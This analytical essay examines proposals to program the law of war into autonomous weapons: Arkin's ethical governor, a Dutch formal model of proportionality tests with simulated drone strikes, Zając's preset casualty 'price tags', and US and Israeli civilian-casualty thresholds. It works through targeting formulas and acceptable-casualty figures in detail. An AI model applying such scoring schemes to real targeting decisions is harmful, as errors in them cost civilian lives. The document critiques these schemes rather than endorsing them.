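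Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler raise a mathematical objection in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014). They prove that a computer cannot always identify the better of two choices, even when it has all the information and chance plays no part. They imagine a robot guarding an engineer who has written the software for a railway switch. The robot should keep her in custody if the software could ever send a trolley towards workers on the track, and let her go otherwise. The robot can read the whole program, but no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether this could happen.

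The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose one program could always predict this correctly. Someone could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever" and running for ever if it is "stops". The prediction would be wrong either way, so no program can always predict correctly. The question about the railway switch is at least as hard. Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which a drone must inspect the software of self-driving vehicles and destroy a convoy only if that software is malicious.

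The theorem rules out a machine that always makes the right moral choice, but it has little bearing on the governor, which can search a finite list of weapons and positions without solving the halting problem. Englert and colleagues accept that their cases may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether humans would do better. They also recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that a robot's software meets its specification. Such a proof could confirm that the governor's software follows its table, but not that the table's limits are right.

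Arkin had answered calls for a ban a year earlier. He did not claim to have a system ready for use, and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* he called the work "baby-steps". He thought robots should be judged by whether they could follow the law better than human soldiers, which he considered possible in narrow situations, but "not soon and not easily". He saw no fundamental scientific barrier and wanted research to settle the question. He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, and said he would not oppose a ban if international society wanted one.

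Arkin told Weng that nobody could yet capture all the laws of war in software, so designers should encode only the laws relevant to a particular task, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He would use such robots only in high-intensity wars between states, not in counter-insurgency. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, an opponent of autonomous weapons, accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, although he still finds such targeting ethically problematic.

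Limiting a weapon to a narrow setting helps most with proportionality when few civilians are likely to be there. Far from any town, the expected harm to civilians may be close to zero, and even a crude table will give a reasonable answer. Clearing a building is a poor example of such a setting, because residents may still be inside and the value of taking the building depends on the wider battle.

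### What became of the governor

The Army project ended around 2010. Arkin had never intended the prototype for use in the field, and he told Communications of the ACM that the Pentagon had given him little feedback.

With money from the National Science Foundation, Arkin's laboratory and Tufts University later adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, which makes it harder for a carer to read the patient's feelings and can damage their relationship. The new governor uses guidance from occupational therapy instead of the law of war, and it prompts a robot to step in when, for example, the patient and carer start shouting at each other. At the time of the interview with Weng, the researchers were testing it on older volunteers and had not yet tried it with patients.

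*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues from 2024 or later, proposes a way to score how ready an autonomous weapon is for a particular mission. The work was funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it reuses the convoy scenario, with the same hospital, apartment building and taxi, as an example. The test would simulate many variations of a mission and give the weapon a number for legal compliance, where 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 means that it meets the minimum legal standard. Letters would mark abilities beyond that minimum, such as an "A" for actively reducing civilian harm. The paper gives no test results, and it leaves a military lawyer to define the minimum. That lawyer would have to decide whether destroying the convoy justified killing the people in the taxi before anyone could score a weapon on the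 mission.

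## A formal model of the legal tests by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers

Arkin's team invented the damage limits in its table and combined several legal duties in a single search for a weapon. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, a Dutch group, later tried to write each duty as a separate formula. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022) describes a hypothetical weapon built from the start around the legal tests that a commander applies when planning an attack. The group wanted to answer critics who say that no machine could apply distinction or proportionality, so they took the most demanding case, a weapon whose software performs all the commander's functions. They note that a smart missile or a decision-support system might need only some of the parts.

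### Learned scores and explicit tests

The model follows the targeting cycle, the steps that US and NATO staffs use to plan attacks, from setting goals to assessing the damage. The software chooses between "decisions", each of which combines a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. Hitting the same tank with two different bombs counts as two decisions.

For each decision, the software predicts the possible results and how likely they are. It scores every result for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm (IH), then averages the scores, giving more weight to likelier results. To get the scores, Kwik and colleagues suggest having people rate a large set of possible results and training a program to predict how people would rate new ones. This assumes that the raters agree closely enough for their ratings to be useful. Deep neural networks could do the scoring, even though their output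 is hard to explain. A separate part of the software then applies the legal tests, using written rules that an investigator can read.

Kwik and colleagues justify the split by pointing out that the law prescribes no method for assessing advantage or harm, and that lawyers often describe these assessments as qualitative and subjective. They conclude that the scoring can be less transparent than the tests. But the transparent part of the software does only simple arithmetic. A court can at least ask a commander for the reasons behind an assessment. An investigator examining the software could confirm that a harm score of 2 divided by an advantage score of 5 is below the limit, and still not know why the program gave the residents of an apartment block a 2.

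The 2022 version of the model can account for the attacker's plan, which Arkin's governor could not, because the commander's goals are an input to the scoring. If the brigade moves its crossing upstream and someone updates the goals, the score for destroying the tank beside the old bridge could fall without anyone re-rating the tank. The revised version in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) is less clear about how the plan affects the score. It lists the general state of operations among the inputs, but its scoring function depends only on the result of the attack. A destroyed tank is the same result before and after the crossing moves, so a designer would have to include the plan in the description of the result for the change to affect the score.

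### One example through all three tests

The first test applies Article 57(3), the duty to choose the least harmful of several similarly useful targets. For any two decisions x and y, the 2022 formula is:

if MA(x) ≈ MA(y) and IH(x) < IH(y), select x; otherwise select y

The proportionality test uses a threshold, p, for the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage. A decision is legal if:

IH(x) ÷ MA(x) ≤ p

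The minimisation test represents the duty to keep incidental harm as low as feasible. It selects decision y if, for every other decision x:

IH(y) ÷ MA(y) < IH(x) ÷ MA(x)

The software also removes any decision that would break a weapons treaty or fall short of the commander's goals. It ranks the rest by military advantage.

Suppose the brigade still needs the bridge on Monday, and the software has four options for helping the brigade cross. The scores are invented, and p is 0.6.

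| Decision | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large bomb on the tank beside the apartment block | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B: small missile on the same tank | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C: small missile on a second tank, near a farm | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D: large bomb on the command post that directs both tanks | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

A, B and C offer the same advantage, so the Article 57(3) test keeps C, the least harmful, and removes A and B. It should also keep D, because no other decision offers a similar advantage. Read literally, however, the formula selects whichever decision happens to be y when two advantages differ. The 2023 version corrects this. The proportionality test removes A, whose ratio is above 0.6, and passes the other three. The minimisation test selects C, which has the lowest ratio.

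Only C passes every test, so only one decision is left to rank. No more than one can ever reach the final ranking, because at most one decision can have a lower ratio than all the others. If two decisions tie for the lowest ratio, the strict formula selects nothing, and the weapon has no permitted attack even though two equally good ones are available.

The result is also stricter than the law. D would bring the most advantage and passed the proportionality test. The duty to minimise harm concerns how an attacker carries out an attack and does not oblige a commander who needs the command post destroyed to attack a tank instead. Kwik and colleagues write that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, but their formula does not allow that choice.

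In other cases, the same formula is too lax because it minimises the ratio rather than the harm. If the advantage of D were 25 instead of 8, its ratio would be 0.16, and the test would select D over C even though D causes four times as much harm.

### The trouble with dividing scores

Dividing one score by another makes sense only if zero means "none" on both scales. In Celsius, for example, zero is the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Human ratings have the same problem unless someone has defined zero to mean "none".

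Suppose two attacks have harm scores of 1 and 3 and advantage scores of 2 and 5. Their ratios of harm to advantage are 0.5 and 0.6, so the software would choose the first. If a different team of raters uses a harm scale that starts two points higher, the same attacks get harm scores of 3 and 5. The ratios become 1.5 and 1.0, and the software would choose the second, even though both teams agree on which attack is more harmful and by how many points.

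A designer could give the harm scale a meaningful zero by reserving it for attacks that hurt nobody and damage nothing. Raters would still have to score deaths, injuries and damaged buildings so that a 4 was twice as bad as a 2. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They write that all commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that it is less clear whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying an occupied hotel. Military advantage is even harder to score because it has nothing like a body count. An earlier working paper, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), by Zurek, van Engers and two other researchers, builds the general scores from more specific ones, such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy's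 activity. That makes the scoring easier to inspect, but each specific score also needs a meaningful zero.

Arkin's table has coarse levels, but it avoids this problem because people only have to put the levels in order, not divide "medium" damage by a necessity of 4.

HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, worries that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality assessments to "mere numerical computations" and push aside legal and ethical judgement. A more specific danger with this model is that an officer who sees ratios of 0.5 and 0.6 on a screen may take them for measurements, when which one is larger depends on the arbitrary number at which the raters' scale starts.

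Another problem with averaging is that an acceptable average can hide a small chance of a disaster. The 2023 version makes this worse by leaving out results whose probability is below a set threshold. It also replaces the harm score with a score for civilian well-being, which falls as harm rises. The 2022 software test described below defined this score as one divided by harm, and a strike expected to kill 150 civilians scored 0.01. On that definition, a strike that killed ten times as many would score about 0.001, and the difference would barely affect the average.

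### Twenty-four decisions by simulated drones

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers tested the formulas in software with Mostafa Mohajeri Parizi, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, and published the results as *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022). Mohajeri Parizi's doctoral thesis, *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures* (2024), gives a fuller account.

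In the scenario, an army is trying to capture a city whose defenders use its smart sensors to track the attackers. Drones have to cut the flow of data in four districts by destroying a data centre or a relay station in each. They carry light and heavy missiles, and only the heavy ones work against targets inside buildings. Each district offers six decisions. The researchers assumed that the drones would almost never misidentify a target or miss it.

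The researchers calculated the scores from the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings affected, then adjusted them with a random modifier, rather than having a program learn to assign them. They set p at 1. One program controlled the drone, and a separate "normative advisor" indicated to it which decisions passed the legal tests. If the law changed, programmers could therefore update the advisor without changing the drone's program.

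The advisor found one lawful decision in District A, none in B, one in C and two in D. In District C, it rejected a strike that would have killed the enemy's president, 50 soldiers and 150 civilians. Mohajeri Parizi calls the results correct, "even for controversial cases". The software applied its rules as written, but some of those rules differ from the law.

The most serious problem is in the proportionality test. When the researchers switched from harm to civilian well-being, they rewrote the test as:

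MA(x) ≤ p × well-being(x)

In the new formula, a greater military advantage makes an attack harder to justify, whereas in law and in the 2022 formula it makes the attack easier to justify. One strike in District A would kill four civilians for an advantage of only 0.05, which is low because a light missile is almost useless against a building. Its well-being score is 0.5, so it passes. If the same strike killed four civilians for an advantage of 0.6, it would fail. The 2023 article contains the same formula.

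If well-being is one divided by harm, a faithful translation of the original test would be p × MA(x) × well-being(x) ≥ 1. None of the 24 decisions would then pass with p set to 1, since the highest product of MA(x) and well-being(x) is 0.48. Anyone who corrected the formula would also have to choose a new p, and the drones' results would depend on that choice.

The thesis includes a second version of the advisor's code, written in the programming language Prolog, which contains a different mistake. The program multiplies the well-being score by p but then compares the advantage with the original score, so the threshold has no effect. The mistake doesn't change the result of this test because p is 1.

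The results for District B show a flaw in how the tests combine. One strike there would kill six civilians. It passed the minimisation test because it had the best balance of advantage and harm of the six strikes, but it failed the proportionality test. Another strike, which would kill two civilians, passed the proportionality test but failed the minimisation test because its balance was worse than the first strike's. A forbidden attack therefore ruled out one that might have been allowed. This made little difference here because the second strike would have achieved almost nothing. A better design would remove disproportionate attacks first and then compare the rest.

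The researchers did correct the rule on ties. The later minimisation test keeps any decision whose advantage multiplied by well-being is at least as high as that of every other decision, so two equally good decisions can both pass. Exact ties are unusual, as Mohajeri Parizi acknowledges, but District D has one:

| Decision in District D | Civilian deaths | Enemy soldiers killed | Advantage | Well-being | Product |
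|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light missile at a relay station on a roof | 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Light missile at a relay station in a field | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Both decisions passed every test. The drone then ranked them by military advantage and chose the roof, which meant four civilian deaths instead of one. Either strike would have cut the district's data flow, so the roof's additional advantage was the death of five soldiers. A lawyer could argue that the two advantages were similar and that Article 57(3) required the drone to choose the field. The software did not apply that rule because the later versions require the two advantages to be exactly equal, while the 2022 formula required them to be only approximately equal.

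The tie also depends on where the well-being scale starts. If every well-being score in District D were 0.1 lower, the products would be 0.39 for the roof and 0.40 for the field, and only the field would pass. If every score were 0.1 higher, only the roof would pass. Moving the starting point of the scale has no military or legal meaning, but it could determine whether one civilian or four died.

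### Who chooses p, and Winter's alternative

Kwik and colleagues define p but do not say who should set it. Mohajeri Parizi describes it only as a number "declared in advance". Zurek and colleagues hold the commander legally responsible for the attack and let the commander set the goals that a decision must meet, which might suggest that the commander should also choose p. A defence ministry, a military lawyer or the manufacturer could choose it instead, and each would probably choose a different value.

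Whoever sets p also needs to know how the raters used their scales. If the raters double all their harm scores, p must double too, or the weapon will no longer make some attacks that it would have made before. The raters therefore have as much influence over what counts as excessive as the person who chooses the threshold. A single p also fixes the ratio of permitted harm to advantage, although the law does not specify a linear relationship. If an advantage of 1 justifies a harm of 0.6, an advantage of 1,000 justifies a harm of 600.

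Elliot Winter, a lawyer at Newcastle University, had proposed a different starting point in 2018. His *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* argues that proportionality resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the best balance of pleasure over pain. The law similarly compares military gain with harm, he says, so states could adapt the measures that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham devised in the eighteenth century for weighing pleasures and pains. Machines would only apply value judgements that people had made in advance.

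Winter looked first at driverless cars, which may have to choose whom to injure in an unavoidable crash. A German expert commission had said that manufacturers could program cars to reduce the number of injuries, but not to favour people by age or sex. It declined to set general rules for choosing between lives, and wanted the car to hand control back to the driver. Winter points out that a weapon may have no time to hand over control, or may have lost contact with its operator because of jamming, so someone has to settle the hard cases beforehand.

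He is more explicit than Kwik and colleagues about who should do this. Policymakers and military officials would work out the standards with programmers, ideally with several states taking part, and they could demand more protection for civilians than the law does. But he deliberately does not specify the algorithms, so his proposal contains no formula to test. He also says the rule requires the gain to outweigh the harm, whereas the treaty forbids only harm that is "excessive" in relation to the advantage. If harm and advantage had a common unit, his version would set p at 1, but no one has found such a unit for ground gained and civilian lives.

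Winter also cites the legal scholars Michael Newton and Larry May, who argue that generations of soldiers and judges have given proportionality a fixed core of meaning. He replies that even if this is true, an unstated shared understanding is of little use to a machine. It also does not give a programmer a value for p.

### What the authors claim for the model

Many of these objections would be fair against a finished product, but Kwik, Zurek and van Engers never presented the model as one. Kwik and colleagues call their main aim "explorative" and do not say whether such a system is feasible or how engineers would build its modules. Zurek and colleagues also do not say how to implement the model in practice, and they assume that some of the necessary functions exist, including the one that separates lawful targets from unlawful ones. They also allow a commander to delegate a single test,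 such as harm minimisation, and keep the rest.

This defence covers the missing modules but not the mistakes in the formulas, which were supposed to be the easy part of the system. It also means the work shows only that a computer could run tests of this kind if it already had reliable scores for harm and advantage and an agreed threshold. That is a narrower result than Kwik and colleagues claim when they say they have demonstrated that the demands for a lawful AI weapon "can theoretically be met".

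Zurek and colleagues have since said much the same about the scores, calling the evaluation of decisions "the key technical and moral challenge" and the most controversial element of their approach. They suggest that a commander could score the harm and advantage, or that the software could do so using formulas or ratings people had supplied earlier. They leave open whether the second option would still count as human control. Mohajeri Parizi also sees the difficulty in the scoring rather than the legal reasoning, and asks whether anyone could build a program to produce the scores.

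Zurek and colleagues planned experiments to test that question. A follow-up position paper, *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), instead addressed how to combine the scores with the uncertainty of any attack. Maathuis and Scharringa (2025) take a different approach in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*. They combine machine learning with expert knowledge and report better accuracy and explainability than existing models. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* presents two models that use Q-learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take. One model counts only physical damage, and the other adds psychological harm, though lawyers still dispute whether it should count. An accuracy figure for any such model measures agreement with the answers its designers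 treated as correct, so people must still decide which answers are correct.

In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a talk to military lawyers in Brussels in June 2026, Kwik (2026) still listed the difficulty of translating the law into concrete specifications among the problems developers face.

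## Zając's proposal that commanders set the limits in advance

Arkin's governor and the Dutch model both need people to supply values before the software can weigh anything. The philosopher Maciek Zając builds his proposal on this requirement. In his 2023 article, he accepts that no software short of human intelligence could judge whether harm is excessive, because that takes a detailed understanding of the social and ethical setting. But he argues that an autonomous weapon follows the instructions of its programmers and commanders, so critics should ask whether people can judge proportionality for it ahead of time. He thinks they often can, and describes three ways to manage the problem: keeping the weapon away from civilians, setting a limit on harm for each named target, and setting a limit for each class of enemy equipment.

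Rebecca Crootof, then a doctoral candidate at Yale, had argued along similar lines in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015). Her example was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that finds and attacks enemy radars. The commander who authorises its use does not know which radars it will hit, but can assess proportionality from the type of target, the area and the time limit. Rieke Arendt, a doctoral candidate at Potsdam, replied on Völkerrechtsblog that a weapon with a real choice of targets must make the final assessment itself and meet the commander's standard in doing so. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine cannot answer to a court, and the person who sends it has still decided on an attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes a position close to Crootof's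 on distinction, the other main rule, arguing that it regulates how weapons are used and not the weapons themselves.

### Places without civilians

A proportionality judgement is necessary only when civilians or their property are close enough to suffer harm and precautions cannot remove the danger. Zając's most cautious solution is to use autonomous weapons only where no such judgement is needed. He includes most naval targets, almost all aerial ones, and those on land in places such as deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. Commanders could also mark off smaller areas for a limited time. A felled tree in a dense forest or a hole in a country road would not count as harm. The ICRC has urged states to adopt a similar restriction.

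Arendt was more sceptical but reached the same limit. She thought staff could assign values to targets beforehand, but that nobody had found a way to quantify the weighing itself. These weapons could therefore lawfully make only attacks unlikely to harm civilians. In *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, the law professor Markus Wagner (2012) also confined them to remote targets with little chance of civilian involvement, and concluded that this would make them ineffective for the large majority of operations. Zając thinks they would still be useful, because military planners now want control of the air and sea most. A fighter jet could fly itself in empty airspace and carry a pilot for complicated attacks on the ground.

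The restriction avoids the proportionality problem but not others. A weapon that mistook an airliner for a warplane, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did, would fail at distinction. The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso writes in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons* (2017) that the ban on attacking soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight applies in almost every setting, whether or not civilians are present.

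### Targets that a commander has named

For important targets, senior commanders already make the proportionality judgement, because only they know the whole plan, and a pilot then carries out the strike under the conditions they set. Zając would let a machine replace the pilot. The commander would choose a particular target and decide how much harm would be excessive. The machine would estimate the harm and strike only if the estimate was within the limit. It might apply the limit more reliably than a pilot, who may understate the harm so that the strike can go ahead.

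Zając says the commander's judgement has an "expiry date". A rail link that matters to the enemy's supplies will probably matter as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. Pilots usually strike within hours of receiving their instructions, and he would limit the machine to a similar period. If the situation changes and nobody can contact the machine, he considers the result no more criminal than what a submarine crew does when acting on obsolete orders.

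This solution is fairly easy to defend, partly because it leaves the weapon so little autonomy. A person has already chosen the target, so the machine is barely an autonomous weapon under the definition that Bruun and colleagues use.

The comparison with a pilot also slightly overstates what the machine can do. *Proportionality in military force* supports leaving the weighing to higher commanders, since low-ranking fighters often overvalue the advantage of their own actions. But it warns that freeing them from any duty to assess proportionality could have horrific results, because they would have to obey however excessive the harm. Zając's machine can stop an attack too, but only when its estimate of harm exceeds the limit, while a pilot might also stop because the enemy has left the building.

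### The price tag on a tank

Commanders cannot name every target in advance. In a war of attrition, they would want autonomous weapons to find tanks, artillery and air-defence vehicles. A weapon with a data link could send its estimate of civilian harm to a commander and wait for a decision. In case the enemy jams the link or the fighting is too fast for this, Zając proposes a limit for each class of target. Every few days, commanders and their staffs would decide how much civilian harm destroying a tank would justify in that sector, and load the figure into the weapon. He calls this a "price tag", a phrase Amoroso had used as a criticism. Armed forces have already used numerical limits on civilian deaths in Iraq and Gaza.

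The scheme relies on an idea from the military lawyer William Boothby, who wrote in 2014 that the "generic military advantage" of attacking a type of object may be known in advance. Losing a tank, for example, usually weakens the enemy, whatever that tank is doing. Zając adds that soldiers at the front already judge targets in roughly this way. They destroy a tank because it might kill them, or because an $80,000 missile is a good trade for a tank worth several million, and rarely because they can tell how its loss will affect the campaign.

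A tank's location often gives it extra value. The machine cannot recognise this, so Zając sets the extra value at zero. If the generic value is the least that any tank in the sector is worth, the machine will underrate some tanks but overrate none, so it should err towards restraint.

In the earlier example of the tank beside the apartment block, the weapon would probably cause three casualties by day and five at night. Suppose the staff set the tank's price tag at four casualties (Zając does not propose a figure). On Monday, when the tank covers the bridge, the weapon can strike by day but not at night. A commander who knew about the dawn crossing might have accepted five casualties, so the limit is stricter than the law requires. On Wednesday, after the crossing has moved upstream, the weapon can still strike by day. This is lawful only if three casualties are not excessive in relation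 to the advantage of having one fewer tank to fight.

The staff therefore have to base the casualty limit on what destroying a tank will be worth on Wednesday. If they set it on Monday with the bridge in mind, they might choose ten, and a weapon still operating on Wednesday could cause ten casualties to destroy a tank that no longer blocks anything. A limit based on the average value of a tank would also be too high for the tanks worth less than the average.

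Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, described an earlier version in 2013, which set the maximum level of harm at "X for a tank". He saw that the starting limit would have to be very conservative and that operators would need to be able to adjust it. But he would also let the software raise the limit itself, for example when it found several tanks together. Zając's basic scheme does not allow this, although he later quotes with approval a suggestion that programmers could build in similar adjustments. Every upward adjustment would remove some of the restraint on which Zając's argument depends.

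| The tank | Its actual value | Likely error with a low price tag |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the bridge | Well above the generic value | The weapon may hold its fire when a strike would be lawful |
| Stays in place after the crossing moves | About the generic value | None, if the staff chose the right figure |
| Has broken down and its crew has left | Close to zero | The weapon may harm civilians for almost nothing |
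| Belongs to a force about to surrender | Close to zero | The same |

### Abandoned tanks and surrendering crews

Zając discusses both cases in which the tank is worth less than its assigned value. He admits that a weapon would probably fail to recognise an abandoned tank, and that destroying it might even deprive the weapon's own side of a valuable capture. He replies that soldiers make the same mistake, that commanders must allow for the weapon's tendency to make it, and that the strike at least stops the enemy from recovering the tank.

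It is hard to allow for the mistake in advance. If the staff think that one tank in four has been abandoned, they might cut the limit for a tank from four casualties to three. That would correct the average over many strikes, but each strike on an abandoned tank could still cause three casualties for almost no gain. The proportion of abandoned tanks could also rise quickly during a retreat, when crews leave damaged vehicles behind. The comparison with soldiers is also limited, because a soldier who sees open hatches and no crew has a reason to call off the attack, as Article 57(2)(b) may require. The weapon would fire even if its camera recorded the same hatches, unless somebody had programmed it to look for them.

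Zając considers surrender in terms of what the commander knows. A commander who knows that the enemy is about to surrender can stop using the weapon. If the commander does not know, nobody can expect the commander or the weapon to act on the information. If the news comes too late to reach the weapon, the case is like that of soldiers who keep fighting because they are out of contact.

This is convincing for a general surrender, which both headquarters would know about first, but much less so for the surrender of one platoon. The soldiers facing that platoon may see a white flag long before their commander hears of it, and if a machine has replaced those soldiers, nobody on the attacking side sees the flag.

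### Wagner, Doswald-Beck and Amoroso

Zając answers three writers who reject fixed values. Wagner, in *The dehumanization of international humanitarian law*, argued that staff cannot work out beforehand how much the loss of a radar station will matter at a given moment. Zając agrees that nobody can set such a value outside the context of a particular war or battle. But if Wagner means that nobody can set it even an hour before the attack, Zając says he must be wrong, because armies then could not lawfully use artillery shells or torpedoes, which also take time to arrive.

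That reply shows that some delay is acceptable, but a shell lands within minutes and the gunners usually know what they are firing at. The reply gives little support to a figure that stays in force for days and applies to tanks nobody has found yet. Zając accepts that the safe period varies and that commanders would have to adjust it.

In his 2012 chapter, Wagner also asked whose judgement the programmers would use. He described a general who watched two hours of video and then ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians inside. The general reasoned that the civilians should have known the compound was now a target, because insurgents had been openly carrying weapons in and out. A staff led by that general would probably set a higher limit on civilian harm than one advised by a human rights lawyer. Zając wants competent lawyers, ethicists and commanders to set the limits, but he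 does not explain how they should settle such a disagreement.

Louise Doswald-Beck, another international lawyer, objected that "it is impossible to state that a factory is worth x civilians". Zając agrees if she means an exact number such as 241. He thinks reasonable people would still accept that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is excessive in almost any scenario, and that killing one is usually not. He says commanders and courts could not apply the rule if nobody could make even these broad judgements.

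He is right about that, but the machine needs a single number and his examples leave a range from one to 100. He concedes elsewhere that plausible answers to such questions can differ by a factor of ten or more. The staff could choose a figure near the bottom of the range. That would fit the view, which Zając attributes to the legal philosopher Adil Haque, that soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. It would also mean that the weapon seldom fired near occupied buildings.

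Zając offers no method for calculating the figure. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who would trade the lives of a nation's own soldiers against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. A military staff could use this ratio to base the figure on how many of their soldiers a tank would otherwise kill, but Zając says that commanders can rarely estimate how many lives an attack will save.

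In a 2020 book that Zając quotes, Amoroso objects that a price tag trivialises the judgement by making it merely quantitative. Amoroso also thinks a careful assessment would give more weight to some civilians, such as children, and would include reverberating effects. Zając refuses to rank civilian lives because he fears that people would come to see the lower-ranked groups as acceptable targets. He says that staffs already have to value infrastructure before an attack, and that computers would help them trace indirect harm. He sees nothing inhuman in following rules that thoughtful people wrote beforehand. Doctors do so in emergency triage, and few people would have wanted local physicians to distribute COVID vaccines by intuition.

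His point about consistency is good. Soldiers make tens of thousands of decisions about similar targets in a war, and a figure that a staff has debated may be less arbitrary than each soldier's instinct. The comparison with medical triage is weaker, because triage divides help among people who all need it, while a preset limit permits an army to kill some people to benefit others.

Amoroso had raised an objection that is harder to answer in a 2017 response to Schmitt. The duty to respect proportionality continues throughout an attack, so the value assigned to a target has to be updated as events change. If people update it in real time, they are controlling the weapon and it is hardly autonomous, but if the machine does so, its software must be far more sophisticated than anything Schmitt described.

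Zając's scheme falls between these options, because the machine estimates the harm before each strike while people revise the target's value every few days. Amoroso did not consider this combination, which keeps the weapon autonomous. But the value can be wrong for days. Commanders can reduce the likely harm by revising the value more often or setting it lower, but the weapon still cannot detect that the reason for an attack has disappeared.

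### Which level of command should judge

Jeroen van den Boogaard, who taught military law at the Netherlands Defence Academy, argues in *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* that writers on this subject often overlook the level of command. Autonomous weapons fight at the tactical level, in individual engagements, but many states assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. Van den Boogaard thinks commanders must estimate both advantage and harm at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. He thinks a machine should not decide at the operational and strategic levels without a human commander, because political and strategic factors matter there. Headquarters could send each weapon constant updates, but an enemy could jam or hack the network. He notes that this danger is one of the reasons for developing autonomous weapons.

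Zając accepts much of this for major targets, which he wants commanders to assess one by one. He compares hunting for tanks to taking pieces in chess rather than winning the game, and thinks staffs can decide about targets like tanks in bulk. Setting a tank's local value at zero allows the weapon to work without information about the wider plan.

Zając's proposal does not account for the combined harm of many attacks. Van den Boogaard imagines a swarm of armed drones attacking moving military targets in a city. Each attack is proportionate by itself, but together they start fires and cut off every escape route for civilians. If the limit were four civilian casualties per tank, 40 strikes on 40 tanks could cause 160 casualties without any weapon exceeding its limit, not counting the people trapped by the fires. Schmitt's suggestion of a higher limit for tanks in a group would allow even more.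 A commander could set a maximum for the whole sector and give each weapon a share of it before launch. That would cap the direct casualties, but somebody at headquarters would still have to foresee the fires.

Zając says that armies would have to prove in tests that their weapons complied with the rule. He also thinks the difficulty of choosing the figures could have a benefit, and quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli's suggestion that autonomous weapons might oblige states to agree on how to calculate proportionality. By contrast, Craig Martin (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* that these weapons would probably have difficulty applying the existing rule reliably and predictably in some operations, and that states should adjust the law to regulate how armed forces use them.

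## Numerical limits on civilian deaths in Iraq and Gaza

Armed forces were using something like Zając's price tag long before he proposed it. In Iraq, the United States limited the number of expected civilian casualties that commanders could accept without asking their superiors, and reporters found in 2024 that Israel had done much the same in Gaza. The targeting software in both wars supported decisions by people, who approved the strikes, so these were not autonomous weapons. But both cases show what can happen to the proportionality judgement when an army expresses part of it as a number.

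### The US cut-off value

The Pentagon called its threshold the non-combatant casualty cut-off value and applied it at the end of the US procedure for estimating harm. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as a trigger for "national-level review", not as a measure of what is lawful.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, gave Defense Daily a different account of the limit's purpose. On 7 October 2001, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, was sure that the four people with Omar were bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida said nobody could prove they weren't civilians and forbade the shot, and Omar drove away. Several months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six and four civilians were present, the commander could strike and the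 lawyers could not block it. If Gersten is right, the limit was partly meant to permit strikes from the start.

For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the limit was 30 expected civilian deaths per strike. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon, later explained that a strike on Saddam Hussein expected to kill up to 29 people was "not a problem", while one expected to kill 30 had to go to the President or the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes him and reports the journalist Andrew Cockburn's finding that officials almost always approved such requests for high-value targets. According to a Senate question from 2009, reproduced in Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009), Rumsfeld personally approved more than 50 such strikes. The Senate question gives the threshold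 as 50, but a Human Rights Watch account in the ICRC's casebook agrees with Garlasco on 30.

Later limits varied by theatre and target. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) gives several, based on interviews with defence officials and a retired officer.

| Where and when | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
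| Iraq, troop surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, troop surge of 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Iraq and Syria, much of the campaign against Islamic State | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| Parts of Ramadi and other areas of intense fighting, by 2016 | 10 or more | Military Times |

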